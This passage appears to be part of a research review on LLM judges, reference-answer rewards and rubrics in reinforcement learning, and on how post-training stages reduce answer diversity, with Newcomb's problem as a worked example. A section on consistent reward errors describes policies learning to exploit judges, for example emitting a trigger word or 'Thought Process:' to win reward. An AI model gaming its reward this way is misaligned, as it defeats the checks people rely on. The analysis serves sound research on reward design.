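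The two studies also label a judge's rejection of a true answer differently. Lee and colleagues count it as a success because the judge followed its reference, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error because the answer was right. Their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are therefore compatible. Qwen-2.5-72B is an exception. It rejected fewer than a quarter of the true science answers but 92% of the true answers in another dataset, which consists largely of questions about who did something. How far a judge defers to the reference depends on the model and the subject, so changing judges may also change how much training penalizes answers that depart from the reference.

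### The judge's own knowledge as a second pull

GPT-4o's behavior suggests a pull toward standard answers that doesn't come from the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this with false references that matched the judge's own mistaken answers. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when they agreed with it. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones. Lee and colleagues infer that judges resist a reference most where their knowledge is strongest.

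In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a judge had to spot invented answers without any supporting passage. It wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own expected answer, which then worked like a hidden reference. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole increase.

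Evidence from judges that work without references is weaker. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that eleven judges graded much better on questions they could answer correctly themselves. They attribute much of this apparent effect to the judges also grading better when the answer was correct, since correct answers are more common on easy questions. On average, each judge called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they were. Without a reference, then, it seems that judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, which helps to explain why developers want references. Lin and colleagues propose having the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference, but on a contested question that would make the judge's own view the standard.

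If judges do favor the usual treatment of a problem as well as the reference answer, replacing the reference may not be enough to reward unusual ideas. Suppose a developer writes a reference answer to Newcomb's problem that uses the simulation argument. A judge like GPT-5 might reward essays that match it, while a judge like GPT-4o might still mark them down for departing from the usual treatment. With a textbook reference, both tendencies would favor the standard answer.

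The evidence for this second pull comes from questions of plain fact. One false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that rejects this answer disobeys its instructions but is right about the book. The same judge might not reject a defensible minority view in philosophy, where its training data probably include good arguments on several sides. GPT-5's accuracy under false references fell by no more than 2.8 points on any dataset, which suggests that the pull may also be weak in some newer judges.

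### Prompts that permit other routes

All the under-crediting that Yeadon and colleagues found when judges had a solution, true or false, occurred even though the prompt already included an obvious remedy. It told judges to credit an alternative correct method that the solution did not show, provided it was "clearly correct". It also told them to be strict and not to invent criteria beyond those the solution implied.

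Judges still under-credited answers despite the permission, though it may have reduced the problem. Yeadon and colleagues can't measure its effect because they did not run the same test without it. When marking against false solutions, judges in the physics study withheld a smaller share of marks than the share of true answers that GPT-4o and GPT-5 rejected in the study by Lee and colleagues, whose prompt contained no such permission. But the judges, questions and scoring also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the permission helped.

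Lee and colleagues tested the opposite instruction, telling GPT-4o to grade only by the reference and set aside its own knowledge. On science questions with random replacements, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1. With plausible replacements, the loss fell only from 22.0 points to 20.2. Adding worked examples to the prompt had no clear benefit on those questions. Since GPT-4o responded only partly to a direct instruction about how to use the reference, permission to depart from it might also have only a partial effect.

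Another option is to require the judge to support each criticism. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source text and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False error reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. For philosophical essays, a similar rule could require the judge to identify a faulty premise or inference before it marks down an argument that does not appear in the reference.

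Any prompt that lets a judge accept answers that depart from the reference could also lead it to accept unsound ones, especially given the leniency that Lin and colleagues found. A fair test would include both sound and unsound departures, with and without that permission in the prompt, and count how often the judge rejects the sound ones and accepts the unsound ones.

### From right answers to contested questions

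In most of these experiments, researchers could decide which answers were sound before they tested the judges. A rounded number is still right, and an annotator can check a summary against its article. If a physics solution and a student's answer contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a judge that trusts the solution has good reason to reject the answer. But two essays on Newcomb's problem can reach opposite conclusions and both be excellent. A judge that treats one essay as the solution would make a mistake that tests with physics questions cannot detect.

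The nearest test in these studies uses essays from a physics course. Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced markers and five models grade 55 sets of short essays on topics that included interpretations of quantum mechanics and the debate between Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper over how science works. The human markers barely agreed on which sets were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between pairs of markers. The correlation between the models' combined marks and the average human mark was 0.088 when the models had no guidance and −0.044 when they had a mark scheme listing course content and possible ideas to include. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

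The models gave a mean mark of 52.4 out of 100 without the mark scheme and 53.6 with it, so the scheme did not make them harsher on average. The human markers' mean was 66.3. But Yeadon and colleagues did not separate essays that followed the scheme from essays that departed from it, so the scheme could still have lowered the marks of those that departed.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the essays several times with the mark scheme, its rankings correlated at 0.85 with one another but hardly at all with the human ranking. A policy trained against this judge could therefore learn a stable preference that the human markers did not share. The study does not identify what that preference favors, and it may have nothing to do with canonical positions.

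A more direct experiment would start with essays on Newcomb's problem that philosophers consider equally good, some recommending one box and some two. A judge would grade each essay once without a reference, once with a two-box reference and once with a one-box reference. The scores without a reference would show the judge's own bias, and the change in scores with each reference would show that reference's effect. The experiment would also measure the difference in scores between equally good essays, which the theory of convergence takes as given.

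## Training experiments with rewards built from reference answers

In a training experiment, researchers train a model on a reward built from reference answers, then compare it with the starting model or with copies trained on other rewards. Such experiments can show whether small differences in score accumulate during training. But most of them measure only whether answers improve, and the few that also measure variety mostly measure it in wording.

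### Rewards from the probability of the reference

The simplest of these rewards needs no judge. RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probabilities that the policy assigns to the reference's n tokens after its own reasoning. Their average is

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Without any reasoning, the same average is r′. The reward is r − r′, or 0 if the difference is negative.

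Suppose that the reference answer to Newcomb's problem is "take both boxes" and that each word is one token. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| What comes before the reference | "take" | "both" | "boxes" | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 | |
| Reasoning for two boxes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning for one box | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0 |

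Reasoning that favors taking one box makes "both" an unlikely next word, so the average falls below its level without reasoning and the reward is zero. When the reference is short, the reward depends on the conclusion, not on the quality or originality of the argument. A careful essay built on the simulation argument earns zero, as does a muddled case for one box, while a completely new argument for taking both boxes earns the full 0.18.

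If the reference ran to several hundred words and set out the textbook argument, the few tokens that state the conclusion would hardly affect the average, and reasoning would score well if it made that argument easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with RLPR and similar methods used references of roughly ten words, so the results are evidence about conclusions more than about arguments.

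Every answer to a prompt has the same r′, so subtracting it affects comparisons within a group only through the cut-off at zero. The cut-off gives the same reward to reasoning that leans slightly away from the reference and reasoning that contradicts it. Yu and colleagues found that leaving out this step lowered scores by 2.4 to 2.7 points on two tests of science and mathematics.

RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards vary little across the eight sampled answers, because the policy learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard. It would probably drop Newcomb's problem if all eight answers favored two boxes, but would keep it if five favored two boxes and three favored one. Such a split is a sign of useful difficulty on a physics question, but may reflect a real disagreement on a contested one. The filter therefore directs training to the contested questions on which the sampled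 answers split.

The probability reward works well on questions with right answers. Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions, and the model's average score on four general tests rose from 44.9 to 56.1. Training with rule-based rewards raised it to 54.7. They also had people mark sampled answers to 50 general questions, then measured how well each reward separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hand-written rules scored 0.61, mostly because they rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A model trained to check answers scored 0.69, and the probability reward beat both. A probability reward can therefore be less likely than a rigid rule to give unusual answers too little credit, at least when those answers agree with the reference.

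Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability of the whole reference as the reward instead of an average over its tokens. They show that training on this reward, which they call VeriFree, has the same objective as training with a checker that accepts only the exact reference string. That is ideal when only one string is correct. But on Newcomb's problem, with a two-box reference, the checker would reject every one-box essay and also every two-box essay whose final answer differs from the reference by a word.

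The two methods also update the policy differently. RLPR reinforces the reasoning together with whatever answer the policy wrote after it. VeriFree reinforces good reasoning and also raises the probability of the reference text, so it teaches the reference's wording directly. This second update is weaker when the reference was less probable after the reasoning. "Take both boxes" is improbable after an argument for one box, so VeriFree does little to make the policy attach that answer to that argument. Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier methods that apply the second update at full strength every time, which could teach a model to answer six after its reasoning arrives at seven apples.

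VeriFree still discourages the one-box argument. Suppose the model samples four lines of reasoning, two for taking two boxes and two for taking one. It assigns the reference answer a probability of 0.8 after each two-box argument and 0.05 after each one-box argument. VeriFree compares each sample's probability with the average of the other three, so the two-box reasoning gets an advantage of +0.5 and the one-box reasoning gets −0.5.

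Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model this way, without a KL penalty. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, rose from 33.3% to 46.9%, nearly matching the 47.0% reached with a model-based checker. On the philosophy questions it rose from 21.8% to 29.5%. Each question has one accepted answer, so the model agreed more often with standard answers in philosophy. The exam doesn't measure whether the model also became less likely to give defensible alternatives on questions without an accepted answer.

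### A bonus for rewording the reference

Huang and colleagues designed DARL to loosen the hold of the reference by adding a small bonus for departing from it. Write r(y*) for the average token probability of the reference after the policy's reasoning, and r(y) for the same average over the policy's own answer. The reward is

(1 − w) × r(y*) + w × Δ,

where Δ = r(y*) − r(y) if that difference lies between 0 and r(y*)/γ, and Δ = 0 otherwise. The default settings are w = 0.01 and γ = 10. (The weight w has nothing to do with the KL penalty, which DARL leaves out.)

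The idea is that if the policy assigns high probability to both the reference and its own answer after the same reasoning, the two probably mean the same thing, so a difference in wording is harmless and should be encouraged. Suppose the reference "take both boxes" has an average probability of 0.80 and the policy's answer, "choose the pair", has an average of 0.75. The difference of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.08, so the answer receives a bonus.

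A one-box answer would usually earn no bonus. After reasoning for one box, the reference might average 0.63 and the policy's own answer, "take only the opaque box", 0.90. The difference is negative, so Δ is zero. The bonus can go only to an answer that is less likely under the policy than the reference, and an answer rarely is when the policy's reasoning has led to a different conclusion. DARL therefore encourages paraphrases of the reference but does almost nothing to encourage answers that disagree with it.

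The bonus is also tiny. At the default settings, it cannot exceed a thousandth of r(y*), while the main term is 0.99 × r(y*), so a rise of about 0.1% in the reference's probability adds more to the reward than the largest possible bonus. That makes the reported gains surprising. Huang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data as RLPR. For Qwen, they report that DARL beat RLPR by an average of 1.3 points on six reasoning tests and 9.5 points on seven more general ones.

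Their own tests with different bonus weights suggest that most of the larger gain has another cause. These are the scores for Qwen on logic puzzles (AutoLogic, English version), programming (HumanEval+) and writing (WritingBench):

| Training | AutoLogic | HumanEval+ | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, as listed in the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| DARL with no bonus (w = 0) | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
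| w = 0.01 (default) | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| w = 0.05 | 43.2 | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| w = 0.10 | 46.6 | 68.9 | 68.3 |

Without the bonus, DARL should be almost the same method as RLPR, yet it scored over ten points higher on the logic puzzles. The bonus can account for only 1.5 points of DARL's 12-point lead over RLPR there. On writing, the bonus may account for the whole 3.4-point gain, but a bonus five times as large gave a smaller gain, and one ten times as large gave less still. On programming, the gain disappeared at w = 0.05. Huang and colleagues interpret the smaller gains as a sign that too strong a bonus distracts from the reference. Ordinary variation between training runs would explain them just as well, and the paper gives only one score for each setting.

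### What the writing scores can show

WritingBench is the test in this comparison closest to open-ended work. A critic model with seven billion parameters scores each piece of writing, so the results measure quality but not variety, and a model that wrote the same good essay every time could score well.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 (doubtful) | 38.3 |
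| Rule-based reward | 20.7 | 54.5 |
| RLPR | 53.5 | 67.5 |
| DARL | 71.6 | 70.9 |

After RLPR training, Llama's writing score fell sharply and Qwen's rose sharply, but the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model that had not. Almost any training that teaches such a model to answer the question will raise its score, and even the rule-based reward added 16 points to Qwen's.

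Llama's score may not have fallen. Five of the seven scores listed for the untrained Llama model on the general tests, including the 66.3, are identical to those of a quite different model lower in the same table. This is probably a copying error, in which case Llama's true starting score is unknown.

A separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues is also evidence against a general decline. They trained the same Llama model with the RLPR reward on 10,000 open-ended requests with full-length reference answers. The model's average score on five tests of open-ended tasks rose from 40.9 to 43.3. Almost all of the rise came from one test, Arena-Hard, where the score went from 34.3 to 48.6. Scores on the other four barely changed, except for a drop of about two points on following precise instructions.

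The training questions may matter more than the form of the reward. The models in the DARL comparison were trained on reasoning questions with short answers, such as a wavelength or a concentration, and then tested on writing. That training could make a model worse at writing essays under any reward. Llama scored only 20.7 with the rule-based reward, which just checks whether the final answer is right, far below its score with RLPR. Overfitting to the reference's phrasing can't easily explain this, because the rule-based reward depends least on phrasing and gave the worst result.

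DARL scored 18 points higher than RLPR on Llama, but Huang and colleagues report no Llama run with the bonus switched off. On Qwen, RLPR and DARL without its bonus sometimes differed by as much as ten points, for unexplained reasons. The Llama results alone therefore can't establish that a lack of variety held RLPR back.

### Entropy and paraphrases

Huang and colleagues offer two more direct measurements of variety. One is policy entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell quickly under both methods early in training. DARL's stayed higher in the middle of training, then levelled off late in training while RLPR's kept rising.

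They interpret DARL's higher entropy as a gain in diversity, and its later levelling off as a sign that DARL avoids excessive randomness. They therefore count higher entropy in DARL's favor but don't count rising entropy in RLPR's favor. If entropy measures variety, RLPR was regaining variety late in training, and if it may instead reflect randomness, so may DARL's lead in the middle of training. Yu and colleagues also saw no collapse of entropy in their own RLPR runs. They credit a setting in the algorithm that leaves more room for raising a token's probability than for lowering it, and DARL uses nearly the same setting.

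We can't learn much about a policy's conclusions from either reading, because entropy rises when the policy splits its probability between "thus" and "therefore", even if it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

For the other measurement, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, paraphrased each reference in three ways while keeping its meaning strictly the same. Huang and colleagues checked 2,000 of the paraphrases by hand and found them all faithful. They then measured how much probability the policies gave to the original references and to the paraphrases during training, and found that DARL gave more to both.

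A model that had overfitted to the reference's exact words should give the original a high probability and the rewordings a low one. RLPR gave the rewordings less probability than DARL did, but it also gave less to the original. The result fits a simpler explanation, that DARL came to put more probability on the reference's meaning, which would leave less for other conclusions. A policy could therefore do better on this test as its conclusions became more alike.

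In one of the paper's examples, the models had to find the wavelength of an absorbed photon, and the reference answer was 154.55 nm. The model trained with RLPR answered 155 nm, and the one trained with DARL answered 1.55e-7 m, which is the same length in a different unit. A preference for varied notation is harmless, and it doesn't affect whether a model can reach an unusual conclusion.

### Key points, style and Self-BLEU

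RLVRR, the key-word and style reward of Jiang and colleagues, seems to be the best counterexample to the worry that training against reference answers pushes models toward standard positions. To test whether the trained model's answers stayed varied, they sampled five answers to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how many runs of words each answer shares with the others. A lower score means less shared wording. The model trained with RLVRR scored 24.0, and one trained with a reward model scored 23.9.

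They also compare the RLVRR model with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 23.7. Its developer had already trained that model extensively, whereas the RLVRR run started from the raw base model. The comparison therefore shows that RLVRR's wording was about as varied as that of a conventionally trained assistant, but not that training left variety unchanged. All seven models in the comparison scored between 23.7 and 27.1, although their average quality differed by a factor of three.

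Self-BLEU can detect copied phrases and stock openings, but not agreement expressed in different words. The answers "The predictor has already filled the boxes, so take both" and "Whatever is inside was settled earlier; grabbing the pair always pays $1,000 more" make the same argument for the same conclusion, but they share no two-word sequence, so Self-BLEU would count them as very different. It would count two essays as nearly identical if they followed the same template and differed only in recommending "both boxes" or "one box".

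Self-BLEU is especially poor at detecting the kind of sameness that RLVRR might cause. The reward depends on scattered key words and leaves the policy free to choose everything between them. A hundred answers could all make the same points, with "predictor", "fixed", "dominance" and "both boxes" in that order, and still share so few longer runs of words that Self-BLEU could stay low.

Jiang and colleagues also used embedding similarity to measure how close models' answers were to the references, on both training prompts and new ones. They compared RLVRR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference token by token. On training prompts the two were almost equal, at 0.84 for RLVRR and 0.85 for fine-tuning. On new prompts RLVRR's answers were slightly closer to the references, at 0.78 against 0.76. The RLVRR model had learned to cover what a reference would cover,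 even on questions whose references it had never seen.

Jiang and colleagues present this as good generalisation, which it is for everyday requests. But because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references, it also means that the policy's answers to new questions resembled GPT-4o-mini's in content. Jiang and colleagues don't report the similarity before training, which would show how far the policy had moved.

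RLVRR leaves some room for disagreement because it uses three references for each prompt and scores each key point by its best match among them. If one reference were a one-box essay, a response taking the same position could earn nearly full marks for content. Using three references instead of one raised the average quality score only from 30.7 to 31.1, but all three came from the same model and probably took similar positions. References written to take opposing positions would better test whether using several references protects minority positions.

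### Rubrics written from references

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

One of the paper's medical examples is a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 units and the recommended initial dose is about 150. The rubric makes "about 150" an Essential criterion. Under the paper's weights, an answer that argued for a different first dose and met every other criterion would earn 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81.

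A chemistry example shows how a rubric can require much more than its reference contains. The one-sentence reference states that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. From this and the question, o3-mini produced seven criteria, including an Essential one that the answer must apply the rule "like dissolves like" and contrast the polarity of the two solvents. The reference gives only the conclusion, so o3-mini drew the expected argument from the question and its own knowledge. The rubric also requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a term in the question that is apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers.

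The method clearly improves answers. On HealthBench, a test in which a judge applies criteria written by physicians to answers in clinical conversations, the best rubric reward beat a judge without a reference by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, it won by 7%. Its advantage over a judge that could see the reference was small. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and compared several rewards on 1,000 others:

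| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points higher when the model had access to the reference answer, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. However, HealthBench measures agreement with what physicians expect, so a policy that converged on standard medical advice would do well on it. Developers mostly want standard advice in medicine, but a test that rewards it can't separate better answers from more standard ones.

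Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can partly make up for not having a reference answer. In another comparison, rubrics written without a reference led to a score of 32.4% when o3-mini wrote them and 34.2% when the stronger GPT-4o did, which closes about half the gap to the 35.9% reached with a reference. The heavy weight on Essential criteria may also be unnecessary. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels ranking the criteria by importance, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. A developer could therefore probably give the expected conclusion less weight without losing much quality, at least in medicine.

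### A rubric for Newcomb's problem

Suppose that a model writes the following rubric from a two-box reference answer. Each criterion counts equally.

1. Concludes that the chooser should take both boxes.
2. Explains that the contents are already fixed.
3. Explains that taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain.
4. Describes the problem accurately.
5. Reasons clearly and without errors.

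The first three criteria name textbook points. An original essay that develops the simulation argument without going through the textbook case meets only the last two and scores 0.4, however good it is. A textbook essay with a serious error in its reasoning meets four criteria and scores 0.8. In a group of four made up of the original essay, the flawed one and two sound textbook essays that score 1.0, the average is 0.8. Training makes the original essay less probable because it scores 0.4 below average, but it neither reinforces nor discourages the flawed essay, which scores exactly the average.

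A dissenting essay can easily raise its score by explaining the points covered by the second and third criteria before rejecting them. An essay that sets out the whole textbook case and then answers it with the simulation argument scores 0.8. Explaining a view before rejecting it is often good philosophical practice, but this reward would favor dissenting essays that all open with the same two explanations, so arguments could become more alike even where conclusions still differed.

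A small change to the rubric removes most of the problem. The first criterion could require a clear conclusion, the second an account of how the choice relates to what is in the boxes, and the third a reply to the best opposing argument. Good one-box and two-box essays could then both score 1.0. Judging would be harder, because the judge would have to evaluate unfamiliar arguments instead of checking for a familiar one.

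Gunjal and colleagues' best method is less mechanical than this calculation, because the judge gives one overall score, which could be more than 4 out of 10 for the original essay. But the judge's instructions are to rate how well the answer satisfies the rubric, so an answer that violates several criteria should get a lower score.

### How strongly training follows a consistent preference

A gap of 0.6 between the textbook essay and the original one matters only if it affects training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. A consistent error is more dangerous because the policy can learn which features of an answer trigger it.

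In one experiment, researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a planted error in the reward, which also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training. When the error rewarded the opening "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When an error applied only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much the rewarded word raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model produced that word at the start of training. In the theory of convergence, the same two quantities, advantage and starting probability, drive concentration.

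Errors in existing judges can have similar effects. Some judges reward empty phrases that sound like the start of an argument. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against such a judge ended up producing "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs. Under the Newcomb rubric, a preference for the textbook conclusion is easy to learn because the judge rewards that conclusion every time and the policy produces it often from the beginning.

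The comparison is imperfect because these errors rewarded worthless answers, while a textbook essay is a good answer. But the algorithm's update depends only on differences in score, so marking down every unusual essay has the same effect as marking up every standard one by the same amount.

One study in mathematics found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that most of these used a language, format or notation the checker did not expect. Correcting the checker's errors raised the trained model's final score only from 51.8 to 54.5. The loss was probably small because the policy can learn to write its answers in the form the checker accepts. This convergence is harmless in mathematics, but on a contested question the rubric may reward a particular conclusion, which the policy could then learn to give.

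### Rubrics that change or aim higher

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method meant to make rubrics less rigid by adding criteria during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the important differences into new criteria.

If an essay with the simulation argument appeared in such a comparison, the model might add a sixth criterion, "considers whether the chooser could be a simulation". The original essay would then score 3 out of 6 and the textbook essay 5 out of 6, which would reduce the gap from 0.6 to 0.33. This can happen only if the policy produces the argument and the model that writes the criteria treats it as a strength. If one essay states the textbook argument more fully than another, the same model could also add a criterion for that.

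*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines how to distinguish excellent answers from good ones, since a reward that confuses them does the most harm once the policy is already good. It recommends writing rubric criteria by comparing strong and varied answers. For Newcomb's problem, those answers would ideally include excellent essays on both sides, so the criterion "concludes that the chooser should take both boxes" would not help separate excellent essays from good ones. But if every strong answer came from models that tend to recommend taking both boxes, that criterion might stay in the rubric, which would then reward increasingly polished versions of one position.

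The gains reported for both methods are in quality, and Gunjal and colleagues did not measure variety either. They tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token and so gives essentially one answer to each question. Such a test cannot show whether other conclusions have disappeared. But their training runs drew sixteen answers to every prompt, so they could have used a classifier to count how often those answers contradicted one another at the first and last steps.

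## Checkpoint studies: the stage of training at which diversity is lost

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of several training stages, so if a finished model's answers are all alike, an earlier stage may be the cause. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample many answers from each, and see at which stage the answers became alike.

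Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, typically has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second is preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The most common method for this stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The third stage is reinforcement learning.

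Early evidence suggested that models lose diversity in the last stage of training. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. But most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could seldom check how much variety the earlier stages had already removed.

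### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could check this for Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI published both the checkpoints and the training data. They tested thirteen checkpoints with seven billion parameters, all built from the same base model. Models in the Think line learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through all three stages. Six further models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

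The researchers used fifteen tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested topics, usually with 500 prompts each. They drew sixteen answers to every prompt, removed any written reasoning, and measured the semantic diversity of the final answers. These are the average changes, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
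|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's figure of −38 includes a partial recovery, because its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and restored about two fifths of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the data, because two models wrote the Think line's examples while the Instruct line's came from several more. That is plausible, but the second round of fine-tuning also dropped the written reasoning, added examples of calling software tools and trained the model for longer, and any of these could have helped. The gain did not last, because preference optimisation then lowered Instruct by 23 points, and the two lines finished at nearly the same level.

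The Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning always leads to the same conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty block of reasoning, which made the models answer directly. On most tasks the answers stayed just as alike. On contested topics, semantic diversity barely rose, from 0.091 to 0.102. It rose more on three summarisation tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that diversity did not recover on any task. However, the summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of failures.

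### Contested topics

PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, many of them about values and controversies, is the closest of the fifteen tasks to Newcomb's problem. Think and Instruct each lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on it, one of Think's largest losses. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 75 points of the loss in Think and 65 in Instruct, while reinforcement learning changed the diversity of either model by less than two points.

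Meanwhile, the score for varied wording on PRISM rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model, much as it did on stories.

Karouzos and colleagues measured stance with a graded score instead of a count of contradictions. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the classifier's probability that one answer follows from the other and its probability that they conflict. Full agreement gives 0, and more conflict than agreement gives a score above 1. On PRISM, Think stayed above 1 and Instruct fell below it, although their semantic diversity was almost identical. Karouzos and colleagues interpret Instruct's score as a sign that its answers had become alike in stance as well as phrasing.

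The score supports that conclusion only weakly. Suppose the classifier judges sixteen essays on Newcomb's problem with complete certainty. If all sixteen recommend taking both boxes, the score is 0. If eight recommend each choice, 64 of the 120 pairs conflict, and the score is still only 1.07. A split of twelve to four scores 0.8, so a score somewhat below 1 could come from a model that still gives the minority answer a quarter of the time. The classifier also compares the first sentence of one essay with the first sentence of the other, then the second with the second, and so on, so two essays that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated.

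### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all sixteen answers and once among only the correct ones. This let them separate real narrowing from the harmless loss of wrong answers. For example, if the first measure fell by 0.20 during training and the second by 0.15, three quarters of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from the disappearance of wrong ones.

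The share that was real narrowing varied greatly:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On programming problems, most of the lost variety was in programs that didn't work. The instructions set conditions on the form of a text but leave its content open, and nearly all the variety lost there was among answers that met the conditions. An essay question is more like that task than like programming.

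Nobody can make this split for PRISM, because contested questions have no list of correct answers. Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless, since a judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct answers more than 80% of the time. A base model asked about Newcomb's problem might misstate the rules or wander off the subject, and losing such answers would also reduce semantic diversity. To settle this, philosophers could mark which of the sixteen answers are defensible, and researchers could then measure the variety among those alone.

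Convergence on a common answer can reduce accuracy on questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, one of the reasoning tests. Taking the most frequent of sixteen answers usually improves accuracy, but on TruthfulQA it made every model less accurate than taking a single answer did.

### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and preference optimisation removed most of the diversity in both Olmo 3 lines, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause there. Little diversity remained when reinforcement learning began, so its smaller share of the loss doesn't show that it was harmless. In Instruct, it removed 5 of the remaining 39 points, about an eighth. On school arithmetic, where its reward applied most directly, it cut Instruct's semantic diversity by 45%, from 0.141 to 0.078.

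RL-Zero looks like better evidence because its models began with all the base model's variety and kept 93% of it on average, though the share varied widely. On a set of everyday open-ended instructions, the variant trained with general rewards kept 49%, and two others kept about 55%. Differences between training runs may explain part of this variation, because one variant trained on code kept 56% while a later one, trained for longer, kept 98%.

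RL-Zero learned little. Its variants answered between 50% and 61% of the arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. We would expect a run that barely changes what a model can do to preserve its variety too. RL-Zero's results therefore do not show what would happen to variety in a run long enough to match the quality of Think.

The ranking of the stages is less clear in other checkpoints. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, on a story-writing task. In the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of checkpoints from another project, fine-tuning caused the largest drop, but PPO, a standard reinforcement learning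 algorithm, then reduced the branching factor further, by about as much as DPO did.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity by chance. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible answers. Two groups of 20 answers were correct, and each group began with nearly half the total probability. All correct answers earned 1 and all others 0, so the objective did not favor either group. But each update used only 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. If one group happened to appear more often in a sample, the update strengthened it more, which set off the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe. The imbalance grew during training, and smaller samples generally made it worse.

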